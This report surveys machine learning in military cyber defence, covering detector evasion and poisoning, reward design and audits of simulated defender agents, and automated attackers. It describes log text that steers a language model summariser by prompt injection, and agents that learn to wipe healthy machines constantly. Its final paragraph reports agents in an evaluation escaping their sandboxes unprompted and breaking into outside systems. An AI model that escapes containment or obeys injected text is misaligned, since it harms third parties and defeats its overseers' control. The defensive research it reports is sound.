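Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, found a similar drop in accuracy using just seven features shared by two collections of records. Their random forest was 95% and 99.8% accurate when tested on the same collection it had trained on, but below 40% when tested on the other. Logistic regression, a simpler method, scored 78% in one of these swaps, but its other scores imply that it labelled almost every record an attack,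 in a collection where about 78% of the records were attacks.

### Few attacks to learn from

An armed force would struggle to supply thousands of labelled attacks from an isolated network. Few attackers reach one, and those who do may stay hidden for months, so their activity is logged as harmless. Secrecy makes it hard to pool confirmed cases with allies or even between services. A red team can stage attacks to train the detector, but then the detector learns the red team's habits. Control systems do give anomaly detection a much steadier baseline than office networks do, because a sensor may send the same kind of reading to the same controller every second.

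War upsets that idea because units move and log in from new places, people work through the night, and traffic takes unfamiliar routes when links fail. DomainTools' *It Always Comes Back to DNS* gives a civilian example from the conflict in Iran in 2026, when one internet domain began to generate 500,000 observations a second. The company links the surge to people tunnelling private connections through DNS, the service that looks up internet addresses. Roman reports that army analysts search DNS traffic for hidden channels through which an enemy controls its software. A surge of harmless tunnelling would make those channels harder to find.

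Attacks also become more common in war, which partly offsets the effect of a higher false-positive rate. Suppose hostile events rise from 100 to 1,000 a day, while the false-positive rate rises from 0.001% to 0.01%. The detector then raises 900 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. Nearly half the alarms are still real, but there are ten times as many to review, so the base needs eight reviewers on duty instead of one. An owner can prepare by recording large exercises and testing the detector on the recordings, though an exercise includes only the disruption its planners thought of.

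### Deceiving a detector

An attacker can also try evasion, which means altering an attack so that the detector scores it as harmless, for example by changing the timing or size of the messages. Zaro tested this under realistic limits. An attacker controls what his own machine sends but not how the victim's server replies, so the test altered only 42 of the 82 features, and in most cases no more than doubled them. The detectors still caught between 91% and 99.7% of the disguised attacks. Hakim and colleagues, who describe no such limits on their evasion test, found that accuracy fell from about 95% to around 50% for two of the models and to 6% for the other two, in a single run with 100 examples.

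The contrast suggests that a detector resists evasion better when it relies on features the attacker cannot change. Developers can also train it on disguised attacks, combine several kinds of detector, and keep the scores secret so that attackers cannot use them to refine their disguises. Decoys help too, such as a file that no honest user has reason to open. Opening it is suspicious, and false alarms should be rare. These measures do not make the detector good at recognising unfamiliar attacks. Zaro's detectors did 24 to 72 percentage points better against disguised versions of known attacks than against attack families that were new to them, so an attacker with a new technique has little need to disguise it.

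Poisoning corrupts the data the detector learns from. An intruder with access to the training records might relabel hostile events as harmless. If the detector regularly retrains on recent traffic, he can also poison it without touching the records, by increasing his activity slowly until his real attack no longer stands out from what the detector has learned is normal. A more selective attacker plants examples that teach the detector to ignore one pattern. The detector still performs well on everything else, so ordinary tests do not expose the change.

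Concept drift makes poisoning harder to prevent because it requires frequent retraining, which gives an attacker more chances to poison the training data. The usual precautions are to record where each training example came from, restrict who can add or relabel examples, and limit how much any one machine can contribute. Before each release, developers compare the retrained detector with the previous version on trusted examples kept out of the training data, and they keep the old version in case they need to restore it. The comparison fails if an intruder was already active when the developers recorded the trusted examples.

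### Language models that explain alarms

Language models may help analysts spend less time on each alarm, real or false. Army Cyber Command collects its network data on a platform called Gabriel Nimbus. It has added NimbusAI, which organises an analyst's work, and GuardianGPT, a chat program. Garrett (2026) writes in *Speed as a Weapon* that soldiers can question the data in ordinary language and receive a briefing for their commander. An Army captain who works on the platform says that it "empowers one analyst to act as many", but neither he nor Garrett gives a measurement.

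If such a tool cut the time to review an alarm from six minutes to one, the 10,090 alarms a day from the first example would need seven reviewers instead of 42, but the number of false alarms would stay the same.

MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports the closest thing to a measured effect, though for a different tool. An AI agent built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to the official whose team built it. Nobody outside the programme appears to have checked the figure, and it does not show whether the work was as accurate as before. Academic measurements can also fail to show whether the work is done correctly. *From Detection to Response* also describes a system that looks up security guidance and writes an explanation of each alert. It found that 93% of these explanations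 cited NIST, but an analyst could still make the wrong decision after reading a well-sourced explanation.

A language model's fluent summary can make a false alarm more convincing than the raw log would, or leave out the detail that shows it is false. Attackers can also influence the summary, because they choose some of the text that ends up in logs, such as file names. The model may follow an instruction hidden in that text as if the analyst had written it. Analysts can guard against both problems by checking the summary against the original events. *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* (Hull, 2026) reports that when an Army cyber protection team used Google's Gemini to plan an exercise, soldiers reviewed everything it produced. Such reviews take up some of the time the model saves.

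A model that is allowed to close alarms by itself is a second detector, so its owner needs to know how often it dismisses a real attack. The Army wants Project Griffin's agents to go further and act on alarms, and its request to industry requires them to tell genuine threats from false positives, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats*. On a network with 10 million events a day and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an agent that acted on every alarm would take about 10,000 needless actions a day.

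## Can a trained agent contain an attack by itself?

An automated defender has to choose which alarms to act on and what to do about each, because acting on every alarm would constantly disrupt the network. Researchers train agents to make these choices on simulated networks. The best agents cut the simulated penalty for an attack to 2 or 3% of what it would be with no defence, but they often do this by wiping machines far more frequently than any base could tolerate. There is very little public evidence of how they perform on real networks.

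### Learning from a score

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward, which in this field is usually a penalty. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on an observation. The policy starts out close to random, and training adjusts it over hundreds of thousands or millions of steps to make actions that led to good rewards more likely.

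The next reward alone is a poor guide, because an action that costs something now may prevent a disaster later. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, give the standard formula for what the agent tries to maximise:

*G* = *r1* + *γ* × *r2* + *γ*² × *r3* + …

Here *r1* is the next reward, *r2* the one after it, and *γ* a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 0.99, a penalty of 10 that arrives twenty steps after the next reward counts as about 8.2.

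Network defence is harder than chess because the agent never sees the full state of the network. That state is everything true of the network at a given moment, including where the attacker is hiding, and a single workstation's disk can hold a terabyte of it. The agent sees only a short summary built from alerts and logs, some of them wrong. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. Because an agent learns by making mistakes, nobody wants to train one on a network that people are using.

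### A simulated attack, step by step

CAGE 2, a public challenge built on a simulated company network, is one of the most widely used practice grounds. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes the network as 13 machines in three subnets, which are sections separated by firewalls. One subnet holds five users' computers. The enterprise subnet has three machines plus an isolated one for the defender, and the operational subnet has four, including the operational server that the attacker wants to disrupt. The attacker is also a program, with partial knowledge of the network, and it takes the shortest route from the users' computers through the enterprise subnet to the server.

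The agent's observation is 52 bits long, four for each machine. That allows about 4.5 quadrillion observations, too many to list the correct action for each, so the policy is a neural network. The agent can do nothing, monitor the network, analyse one machine more closely, remove the attacker's programs from it, restore it by wiping it and reinstalling a clean copy, or set up a decoy service for the attacker to waste time on. Counting each combination of action and target, it has 145 choices.

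At each step, the agent loses 0.1 points for every user computer the attacker controls, and 1 point for each enterprise machine or operational server it controls. The agent also loses 10 points when the attacker disrupts the operational server, and 1 point each time it restores a machine. The table applies these penalties to a short, invented attack, in which the attacker moves first at each step and advances faster than the simulation would allow.

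| Step | Attacker's move if nobody stops it | Agent only watches | Agent keeps restoring the enterprise machine | Agent restores the user's computer at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes over a user's computer | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| 2 | Takes over an enterprise machine | −1.1 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | Takes over the operational server | −2.1 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 4 | Disrupts the operational server | −12.1 | −1.1 | 0 |
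| Total | | −15.4 | −3.4 | −1.0 |

In the middle course, the attacker retakes the enterprise machine at every step from the user's computer, which the agent has left alone. Restoring that computer at the start gives the lowest total penalty, if the attacker has no other way in. But at step 1 it looks like the worst choice, because its penalty is ten times that of waiting. The agent also has only four bits to suggest that anything is wrong. It could analyse the computer first, but that would give the attacker another step.

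### What a badly chosen reward does

The penalty for restoring a machine determines how much evidence the agent needs before it wipes one. Suppose an enterprise machine shows signs of trouble, and an attacker on it would stay for ten steps, for a total penalty of 10 points. If *q* is the probability that an attacker is present, waiting loses 10 × *q* points on average and restoring loses 1. An agent that has learned these penalties will wipe the machine whenever *q* is above 10%, and at that threshold nine out of ten wiped machines are healthy. If losing the machine for an hour does five times as much harm as the designers assumed, the agent should wait until *q* reaches 50%.

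The agents that Bates and colleagues trained on CAGE 2's standard reward behaved much as the middle column of the table describes. They spent about 86 of the 100 steps in each episode, or practice run, restoring machines, mostly enterprise ones. Bates and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalties. One restore loses as many points as leaving a user's computer in the attacker's hands for ten steps, so the agents tended not to restore those computers and to fight over the enterprise subnet instead. By the published averages, the agents lost about 99 points an episode, and their own restores would account for about 86 of them.

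The alternative, here called the all-clear reward, was much simpler. The agent earned a point for each step on which no machine was compromised and the attacker was still confined to the users' subnet, and nothing otherwise. No action was penalised. The researchers trained 25 agents on each reward and tested every agent for 1,000 episodes.

| Average per 100-step episode | Standard reward | All-clear reward |
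|---|---|---|
| Restores of users' computers | 16.3 | 62.9 |
| Restores of enterprise machines | 57.4 | 3.0 |
| Restores of the operational server | 11.9 | 0.4 |
| Times the attacker gained full control of an enterprise machine | 21.8 | 1.3 |
| Times the attacker gained full control of the operational server | 8.1 | 0.3 |
| Times the attacker disrupted the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 |

The all-clear agents restored fewer machines, 66 against 86, and kept the attacker among the users' computers, where it could do least harm. But the attacker disrupted the operational server about nine times as often. The average number of compromised machines was only slightly lower, at 1.29 against 1.41, and in the worst 5% of cases it was higher, at 3.11 against 2.02. Bates and colleagues suggest that more tuning might fix this, or that the surest way to protect the server may be to sacrifice the enterprise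 machines, which they consider untenable in practice. A company would probably agree, but the captain of a destroyer might well give up every office computer aboard to keep the missiles working, so the right reward depends on what the network is for.

A simple reward does not always make an agent use disruptive actions sparingly. The same study used Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator in which the attacker always enters through the same machine and tries to attack on 90% of steps. When the attacker moved first, agents trained on the all-clear reward restored a machine on every one of the 100 steps. This was the best possible policy by the study's own measure, because the attacker never held more than one machine and never kept it. With a half-point penalty for each restore, agents still restored a machine on 81 steps. An agent will wipe machines constantly if that works and it has no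 reason to avoid it, and the simulator has no users whose work would be disrupted.

Hicks and colleagues draw the same lesson about users and want simulated networks to include realistic harmless activity, or an agent may learn a defence that succeeds while blocking the people it is meant to protect. They also prefer simple rewards tied to the goal over long lists of hand-tuned penalties. That advice came from a workshop of 25 specialists in November 2025, but several of the same researchers wrote the study of rewards, so the two are not independent.

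### From NATO's idea to five cooperating defenders

Military interest in such agents is older than the simulators. In October 2017 a NATO research group held a workshop in Prague on autonomous agents for cyber defence. Its members imagined software that would run on a vehicle or ship, watch for hostile programs and fight them without human help. In battle the enemy may jam the links to human specialists, so the agent would have to observe, plan and act using only what was on board. It might also have to hide from an attacker trying to delete it.

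The CAGE challenges gave researchers a common test for part of that idea. The defence research partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand has supported the series, which has become more complicated with each round. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) describes the latest, CAGE 4, from 2024. It has two deployed networks, each with two security zones, and a headquarters network of three subnets. Each subnet has 16 machines. One agent defends each zone, and a fifth defends the headquarters. The attacker starts in a contractor's network that nobody defends and can spread until it is active in several subnets at once.

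CAGE 4 is closer to military work than CAGE 2 in several ways. Each of the five agents observes only its own part of the network. Some alerts are false alarms, and some attacks raise no alert. The agents can block traffic between zones but are penalised if simulated users need the connection. One operational zone matters more in the mission's second phase, and the other matters more in the third. Analysing a machine or setting up a decoy takes two time steps, removing an attacker takes three, and restoring a machine takes five.

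All five agents share a score that starts at zero and falls when users lose work, cannot reach a service or suffer a completed attack. An episode lasts 500 steps. These are some of the published averages, collected in Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*:

| Defender | Average score |
|---|---|
| No defence | −6,593 |
| KEEP, fifth of 14 in the 2024 contest | −194 |
| ACDZero, which searches ahead through possible moves | −150 |
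| H-MARL Expert, which divides the job among smaller policies | −130 |
| Winner of the 2024 contest | −114 |

All of these agents did far better than no defence, but the differences among them are much harder to interpret. The four teams that beat KEEP in the contest published neither code nor trained agents, so later researchers have mostly compared their own agents with KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two that anyone can run.

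### The audit

In November 2026, Rice and colleagues published an audit of those two defenders. They closely reproduced both published scores, then recorded what each agent ordered, what the simulator did and what was true on the network. The audit found three problems with treating a CAGE 4 score as a measure of skill.

The score includes a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables. Each order to restore a machine deducts one point, and these deductions make up 41% of KEEP's total penalty. In the audit, H-MARL Expert scored about 51 points better than KEEP, and 40 of those points came from issuing fewer restore orders. Wiping fewer machines is a real advantage, but a reader of the ranking would suppose that H-MARL Expert was mainly better at stopping the attacker.

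The one-point penalty also applies to orders that have no effect. If an agent orders a restore while it is still restoring another machine, the simulator discards the new order without an error message and deducts the point anyway. KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid this by checking whether they are busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL Expert's check, its score fell from −136 to −282, although the simulator carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes. Dudman and Bull had noticed the discarded orders a year earlier and made their agents wait, so that they would not learn from actions that never happened.

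Luck also has a large effect on scores. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and the contest's scoring script did not fix the random numbers. KEEP's average score over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6 points, but less than 5 points separated first and second place in the contest. If the leaders' scores varied as much as KEEP's, the contest did not show which of them was better. Scores varied much more when Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times with a repaired version of its training program. The three resulting agents scored −317, −219 and −190. A navy that bought the training recipe instead of the finished agent might get a much worse defender.

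For a military user deciding which agent to trust near a fuel database, the most useful number in the audit is the share of an agent's restore and removal actions that were right, which the ranking leaves out. KEEP restored 77 machines per episode, but the attacker was present on only 46% of them, so it wiped about 42 healthy machines per episode. It also tried to remove the attacker from a machine 103 times, and was right 24% of the time. Across both kinds of action, KEEP was right 33% of the time. H-MARL Expert's developers report 73% for their agent on a slightly stricter test.

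Both agents also depended heavily on the attacker behaving as usual. Rice and colleagues wrote a second attacker that used the same techniques but behaved differently. It gained full control of machines sooner, went back to those it already held and spent more of its time disrupting them. Against this attacker, both agents' penalties rose about sixfold, KEEP's from 187 to 1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from 136 to 843.

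The audit also tested a supervising program that knew exactly which machines the attacker held and could order the agents to restore them. When it gave orders as soon as it saw a target, only 61% took effect on KEEP and 36% on H-MARL Expert, because the simulator discarded orders sent to busy agents. Against the harsher attacker, waiting until an agent was free improved the scores by 173 and 316 points respectively. The supervisor was a simple rule with perfect information, and a person would know less. But an officer supervising the agents could lose orders the same way if the software did not alert her that they had not been carried out.

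The audit covers one simulator and two agents. Its criticisms make most claims of steady progress doubtful, but they do not show that learned defence fails. Rice and colleagues checked five published comparisons, and none gave all the information needed to tell whether its scores were comparable. One compared a team of seven agents with others that used the standard five.

### Networks that change size

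Most trained agents are also limited to the network they trained on, but a deployed headquarters gains and loses machines every day. A CAGE 2 agent has 52 inputs, four for each of the 13 machines on its network. Adding one machine would require 56 inputs and a new set of actions, so someone would have to rebuild and retrain the agent.

Dudman and Bull, of the British company Riskaware, tried to remove this limitation in CAGE 4. Their program represents the observed network as a graph, with points for machines and other features and lines between those that are connected. A neural network processes the graph and adds up the information about all the machines, producing a summary of 70 numbers however many machines there are. The policy uses this summary to choose one of five actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host". Ordinary code then identifies that machine. It ranks machines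 with alerts about both a malicious program and a malicious connection highest, followed by those with only the program alert, then those with only the connection alert.

According to Dudman and Bull, these agents defended as well as ordinary ones and wasted fewer actions. A single trained agent, copied to parts of the network with different layouts and sizes, did better still. These agents are an advance for military use because an officer can understand an order to re-image the most compromised machine and check which machine the code picked. But the copies faced only CAGE 4's own subnets, so the experiment does not show how the agent would cope with an unfamiliar network, where different software produces different alerts.

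The fixed ranking also ignores how important each machine is, because CAGE 4 doesn't give the agent that information. The code takes the first machine with the worst alerts, which on a real network could be a clerk's laptop or the server that passes orders to aircraft. An attacker who learned the rule might set off both kinds of alert on an important machine to make the defence wipe it.

### Language models as defenders

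A defender agent built on a language model avoids some of this trouble. It starts with considerable information about networks, can process a description of a network of any size, and can produce a reason for each action. But researchers have hardly compared such agents with trained ones on equal terms. Castro and colleagues put language models into CAGE 4 in 2025 and compared them with a version of KEEP that they had retrained. Rice and colleagues note that the comparison used two episodes against five attackers. If the scores varied between episodes as much as KEEP's did in the audit, an average over two episodes would have a standard error of about 45 points, nearly as large as the difference between KEEP and H-MARL Expert.

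Castro and colleagues also left "do nothing" out of the language model's list of actions, to keep it active. They sorted 499 of its actions from one episode by the reason included in its output. In one group of 101, the typical reason was that a decoy was still being set up, but the model ordered an analysis, and the simulator discards orders like these. A badly written instruction can lead a language model to take pointless actions, much as a badly chosen reward can with a trained agent. The reasons in the model's output made this mistake easy to find.

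Language models can also help train other agents. Jiang and colleagues used one to write the reward for a team of CAGE 4 defenders. They reported their results using that reward rather than the challenge's own score, so it is unclear from their results whether the team defended the network better than KEEP.

### Britain's attempt to leave the simulator

Dstl's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme is the fullest public attempt to move trained agents onto real equipment. It funded Bates and colleagues' work on rewards jointly with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In 2024 Dstl agreed to work with DARPA and Canada's defence ministry on AI for cyber security.

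Hicks and colleagues describe four training environments that ARCD built, each more realistic than the one before:

- Yawning Titan is an abstract model for trying out ideas quickly.
- PrimAITE simulates what information machines need to exchange and how users and attackers typically behave.
- Imaginary Yak, which is not public, runs real software on virtual machines and in containers, which are isolated packages of software.
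- PalisAIDE combines virtual machines with physical hardware.

An agent may need millions of practice steps, which would take far too long on hardware where reinstalling a machine takes several minutes. The plan was therefore to train an agent in PrimAITE, which is faster, and then move it to PalisAIDE, which is more realistic. That move is the important test for a programme aimed at ships, aircraft and vehicles, because a wrong action on their control systems has physical effects.

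The public account of the result gives little detail. J. Short, who also co-wrote a general paper on the programme, reported it to a NATO symposium in 2025. Hicks and colleagues summarise his report as "some success", achieved with much engineering work to overcome differences between the simulation and the real system. Their summary does not give the number or kind of attacks, how many the agent contained, how often it acted against a healthy machine, or whether its actions disturbed any equipment. The account is good evidence that an agent trained in simulation can be connected to real machines and do something useful there, but it cannot show that the agent is reliable enough to run unsupervised. It also comes from people connected with the programme.

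### How far do simulated results carry?

Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The first is the simulated network, with its machines, users and attackers. The second is the way designers turn network defence into observations, actions, steps and rewards. Even a perfect copy of a ship's network would leave the second part open. For instance, a designer may give the agent a bit that indicates whether a machine is compromised, when no real monitoring tool could determine this for certain. The specialists at the workshop called such inputs "magic" observations.

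Time is one of the hardest things to represent in a simulator. Simulated attackers and defenders usually take turns, whereas real attackers move whenever they like. Bates and colleagues tested how much this matters on a 50-machine network in Yawning Titan. When the attacker always moved first, agents trained on the all-clear reward held the attacker to an average of 0.9 machines. When the order varied, the attacker sometimes got two moves in a row, and the average rose to 27 machines, even though the agents had trained with the varying order. The best of the 25 agents still held the attacker to fewer than one machine, so the harder task was possible, but most training runs failed to produce an agent that could do it.

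The length of training episodes is a related problem. An agent trained on runs of 100 or 500 steps isn't rewarded for anything that happens later, but a state's spies may wait in a network for months before they act. Hicks and colleagues recommend open-ended training for such cases, and training against attackers that change their methods, including some that learn alongside the defender.

Compromised machines are also far more common in the simulators than in real networks. In the audit, the attacker held on average 19% of the machines that KEEP was able to restore, and even then more than half of KEEP's restores hit healthy machines. If an attacker held one machine in 1,000, and KEEP distinguished compromised machines from healthy ones no better than it did in the audit, only about one restore in 280 would hit a compromised machine. Retraining the agent on a network where compromises are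 rarer would probably teach it to act less often, but it would also give the agent very few attacks to learn from. The same shortage makes it hard to train a detector.

The simulations do show that a program can learn to coordinate several defensive actions against an attacker it has faced in training. They are also an inexpensive way to find bad rewards and fragile policies before anyone connects an agent to a real network. An agent that wipes healthy machines in CAGE 4 is unlikely to be more careful on a warship. A good score in CAGE 4 is much weaker evidence of safety, because it depends on the attacker behaviour, reward values and pace of events that the designers chose.

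Real networks already have software that isolates or wipes machines without human approval. It follows playbooks, which are fixed instructions triggered by a particular signature, much like the old rule that locks an account after ten wrong passwords. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in everyday use that learned its responses through reinforcement learning.

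## How are automated attackers used to train and test defenders?

Defenders, whether programs or soldiers, need attacks to practise on. Real attacks are too rare and too dangerous to learn from, so armed forces stage their own. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to test it. A purple team brings attackers and defenders together in one exercise so that each side can see what the other did. Programs now do part of the attackers' work in network tests, exercises for people and the training of defender agents. In 2026, some of these programs also attacked real organisations that were not part of the tests.

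### Replaying known attacks

The simplest automated attacker works through a list of techniques that real intruders have used. Caldera, a free tool from the American research organisation MITRE, is a common choice. At the air base, such a program might upload a harmless file through the contractors' web page, log in to several machines with the supply clerk's password and connect to the fuel database. It records the time of each step. The purple team compares this record with the alarms, fixes any gaps in detection and runs the attack again.

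With the base's usual delays, the time to detect (from the start of the attack to the first correct alarm) is 5 minutes, and the time to contain is 46 minutes. The team must also count the hours of fuel service lost while the database is isolated. Otherwise, disconnecting everything at the first alarm would look like an excellent defence. Investigators may never learn when a real intrusion began, so only a staged attack gives an exact time to detect.

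A replay tests only the techniques on its list. A team that runs the same list every month may also tune its detectors to details of the program, such as the name of its test file, and still miss a person using the same technique. On control systems, even a scan can set machinery moving, so the replay is safer on a copy of the network. *COHORT* (2026) replays attacks on emulated networks to find out how to harden them.

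CASTLE, a DARPA programme, aims to automate the work of building realistic copies of networks. At its launch, DARPA (2022) complained that security assessments are expensive and often give the owner nothing to act on. MeriTalk reported that the programme would run for about four years and had three parts: creating realistic network environments, learning how to defend a network while keeping it in operation, and listing the routes an attacker could take. DARPA's *Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments* adds that the agency will release the resulting datasets so that outsiders can compare defences. One product is a testbed at Vanderbilt University that emulates the CAGE 2 network. Researchers used it to show where the simulator and the emulated network differ, according to SoS-VO's progress report *Research Team Status*. Nobody seems to have published an overall evaluation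 of CASTLE, so it is unclear whether its tools make assessments quicker or better.

The US Army plans to use automated purple teams. Pugh, its principal cyber adviser, told AFCEA's conference in August 2026 that the teams would assess the security of "our current network and our vendors". He gave no date and did not say what they would measure.

DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reports that Army Cyber Command already uses agents in red team roles. A task force of eight to ten people, set up in April, built and trained its first agents in about 45 days, without using the large commercial models. Eubank, the command's head, says that people oversee each mission and that no agent may yet accept a risk on its own behalf. He did not say how many weaknesses the red team agents had found, or whether they had disrupted anything.

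### Opponents for people

The Army's GHOSTCREW assists human attackers rather than replacing them. *Red Team Deployed* (2025), an announcement by the contractor Peraton, describes software that observes a red team operator and recommends tools, ways to use them and an overall strategy. It also stores what it learns from operators for later missions. FedTech reports that the operator makes the final decision, and Roman writes that junior operators benefit from the experience of veterans.

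A more skilful red team should give defenders a harder exercise. But if every red team takes advice from GHOSTCREW, their attacks may become more alike, and defenders may learn to stop its style of attack instead of an enemy's. Neither the Army nor Peraton has published results that show whether either happens.

An automated opponent can also attack the trainees directly. Unlike a fixed replay, a responsive program looks for another way in when they block its route. It can also serve as the same opponent for a hundred teams, which no human red team could do. There seems to be no public account of a NATO or allied exercise in which AI played the enemy.

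The closest evidence comes from Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range (a network built for practising attacks). Sweden has used Crate in national and international exercises since 2008. Its tools include Lore, a program that chooses attacks using a mixture of machine learning and simpler rules.

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026), the automated attacker Lore attacked a network of 37 virtual machines for two hours at a time. Like the air base's network, it was used to track maintenance, buy spare parts and store salary data. Simulated employees sent emails and opened files, which set off false alarms. The defender could only shut a machine down or cut its traffic with other parts of the network.

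At each step, the defender received a penalty for every machine that Lore fully controlled, based on how much the confidentiality and integrity of the machine's data mattered. It also received a penalty for every machine it had shut down, based on how much users needed that machine, and half that penalty if it had only cut the machine's traffic. The defender had no command to reverse either action, so a mistake in the first few minutes added penalties for the rest of the session. The table gives average total penalties with the simulated employees present. Lore ignored machines off the fastest route to its target in one setting and explored more freely in the other.

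| Defender | Lore takes the direct route | Lore explores |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule that acts on every recognised sign of attack | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained without false alarms | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with some false and missed alarms | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

The people did far better than the agents, mainly because they ignored more false alarms. When Lore took the direct route, the better agent limited the cost of the attack to 1,655, compared with 2,141 for the people. But its shutdowns and blocks cost 4,157, about five times as much as the people's. Even the people did slightly worse than no defence in that setting, because Lore took few valuable machines and every defensive action had a high cost.

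Only five people took part, three in one setting and two in the other, so their averages are rough. They also saw the full monitoring display, while the agents received a simplified summary of the alerts. The test is still more informative than a simulator score, because the agents had to handle real software, delayed reports and commands that sometimes got lost. According to Nyberg and colleagues, earlier tests of learned defenders outside simulators used networks of fewer than ten machines. The simulated employees also made the test more realistic. They raised the better agent's average cost by about 80% when Lore took the direct route and by about 11% when it explored, mostly through false alarms, so a range without them would make a defender look better than it is.

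The Swedish test compares people with agents. No published study seems to compare people who trained against an automated opponent, such as GHOSTCREW, with people who trained without one. A fair trial would randomly assign teams to one kind of training or the other, then measure both groups against an attack that neither had practised. Suppose the time teams take to contain an attack has a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and the Army wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10-minute improvement. By the usual formula, each group needs about 16 × (20 ÷ 10)² = 64 teams, or 128 in all. Without such a trial, claims that these tools improve training rest on the opinions of the people who build and buy them.

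### Learning to beat one opponent

In the Swedish test, the attacker's strategy affected the agents' costs more than any other factor. A defender that trains against a single attacker can overfit, learning that attacker's behaviour instead of how to defend the network.

A cross-test pits each trained defender against an attacker it did not face in training. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) ran one with two scripted attackers from the CAGE simulations: B-line, which knows the network's layout and heads straight for the operational server, and Meander, which explores without knowing the layout. The paper tested each defender for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps and scored it by penalties, where lower is better.

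| Defender | Trained against | Average penalty against B-line | Average penalty against Meander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | B-line | 17 | 201 |
| Earlier design | Meander | 124 | 30 |
| Improved specialist | B-line | 13 | 270 |
| Improved specialist | Meander | 25 | 18 |
| The two improved specialists with a selector | Both | 13 | 18 |

The improved B-line specialist's penalty was about 21 times higher against Meander, which it had not trained against, than against B-line. It did better than the earlier design against B-line but worse against Meander, so a buyer who saw only the B-line score would have chosen the more fragile defender. B-line's knowledge of the network makes its moves predictable, so a defender can learn its route. Meander moves more randomly, so a defender has to learn to protect more of the network, and the improved Meander specialist did well against both attackers.

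The selector in the last row observes the first four steps, identifies the attacker and hands control to the matching specialist. It identified the attacker correctly every time, but there were only two possibilities. One version distinguishes Meander from B-line because only Meander scans two different machines within those four steps. The selector chooses only once per episode, so an attacker that started like B-line and then began to explore would face the wrong specialist for the remaining 96 steps.

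Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, found that their defenders did worse against a new attack strategy, even though it was less efficient than those they had trained against. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points to a case that matters for armed forces, in which a defender trained against fast programs faces a slower human attacker for the first time.

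Better designs can narrow the gap. In a similar cross-test, the agent in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) had an average penalty of 16 against B-line after training only on Meander, and 21 against Meander after training only on B-line. Both are large improvements on 270, although the two attackers still came from the same simulator and targeted the same server.

### Attackers that learn

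Researchers can also let the attacker learn. Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, trained a language model to attack defenders in CAGE 4, the later simulation with five cooperating defender agents. The training loop has four steps:

1. A program condenses the logs of past attacks into a short summary.
2. The model reads the summary and writes a plan of attack.
3. A second model turns the plan into code, which runs against a trained defender in a sealed simulation.
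4. The result becomes a score, and training adjusts the first model to make plans with good scores more likely.

The attacker learned to avoid decoys and to change its priorities during an attack. It made the average result across four defenders 628% worse, which would turn a penalty of 100 into 728. The model was small by current standards, but after practising against the defenders it did better than much larger models that had not.

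A learning attacker is not always needed to expose a defender's weaknesses. In their audit, Rice and colleagues created a harsher attacker by changing a table of probabilities by hand. For instance, they raised from 50% to 80% the chance that it would try to break into a machine it had just scanned. Such small changes raised two defenders' penalties about sixfold, which suggests that these defenders are fragile even without a clever opponent.

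Masukawa and colleagues' attacker could also practise repeatedly against the defender it was going to face, an advantage a real attacker might lack. An enemy could get the same practice by stealing a copy of the defending agent or buying the same product. An armed force should therefore protect its trained agents as it protects its codes, and be ready to retrain them if one leaks.

The defenders in that experiment did not learn from their defeats. When both sides learn, they usually train in turns. The defender practises until it can beat the current attacker, then the attacker practises until it can beat the improved defender, and the cycle repeats. This can continue without lasting improvement, because a defender that learns to stop a new attack may forget how to stop an old one. Developers can guard against this by keeping earlier attackers and mixing them into later training.

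*Towards Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (2024) trained defenders against two kinds of machine-learned attacker, one that spread ransomware and one that imitated a state's long-term spies. Defenders trained against several kinds of attacker did better on average, and some of what they learned also helped against kinds that were not in their training. This supports training against varied attackers, but the evidence again comes from a simulation. Before relying on a defender, an armed force should test it against at least one attacker that the defender's developers have never seen, written by people with no stake in the outcome.

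### When a test reaches real systems

A capable automated attacker makes a better test, but it can also do more harm if it escapes. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026 during ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, without being told to, agents escaped their isolated environments, reached the internet, and broke into both Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and parts of OpenAI's own research network.

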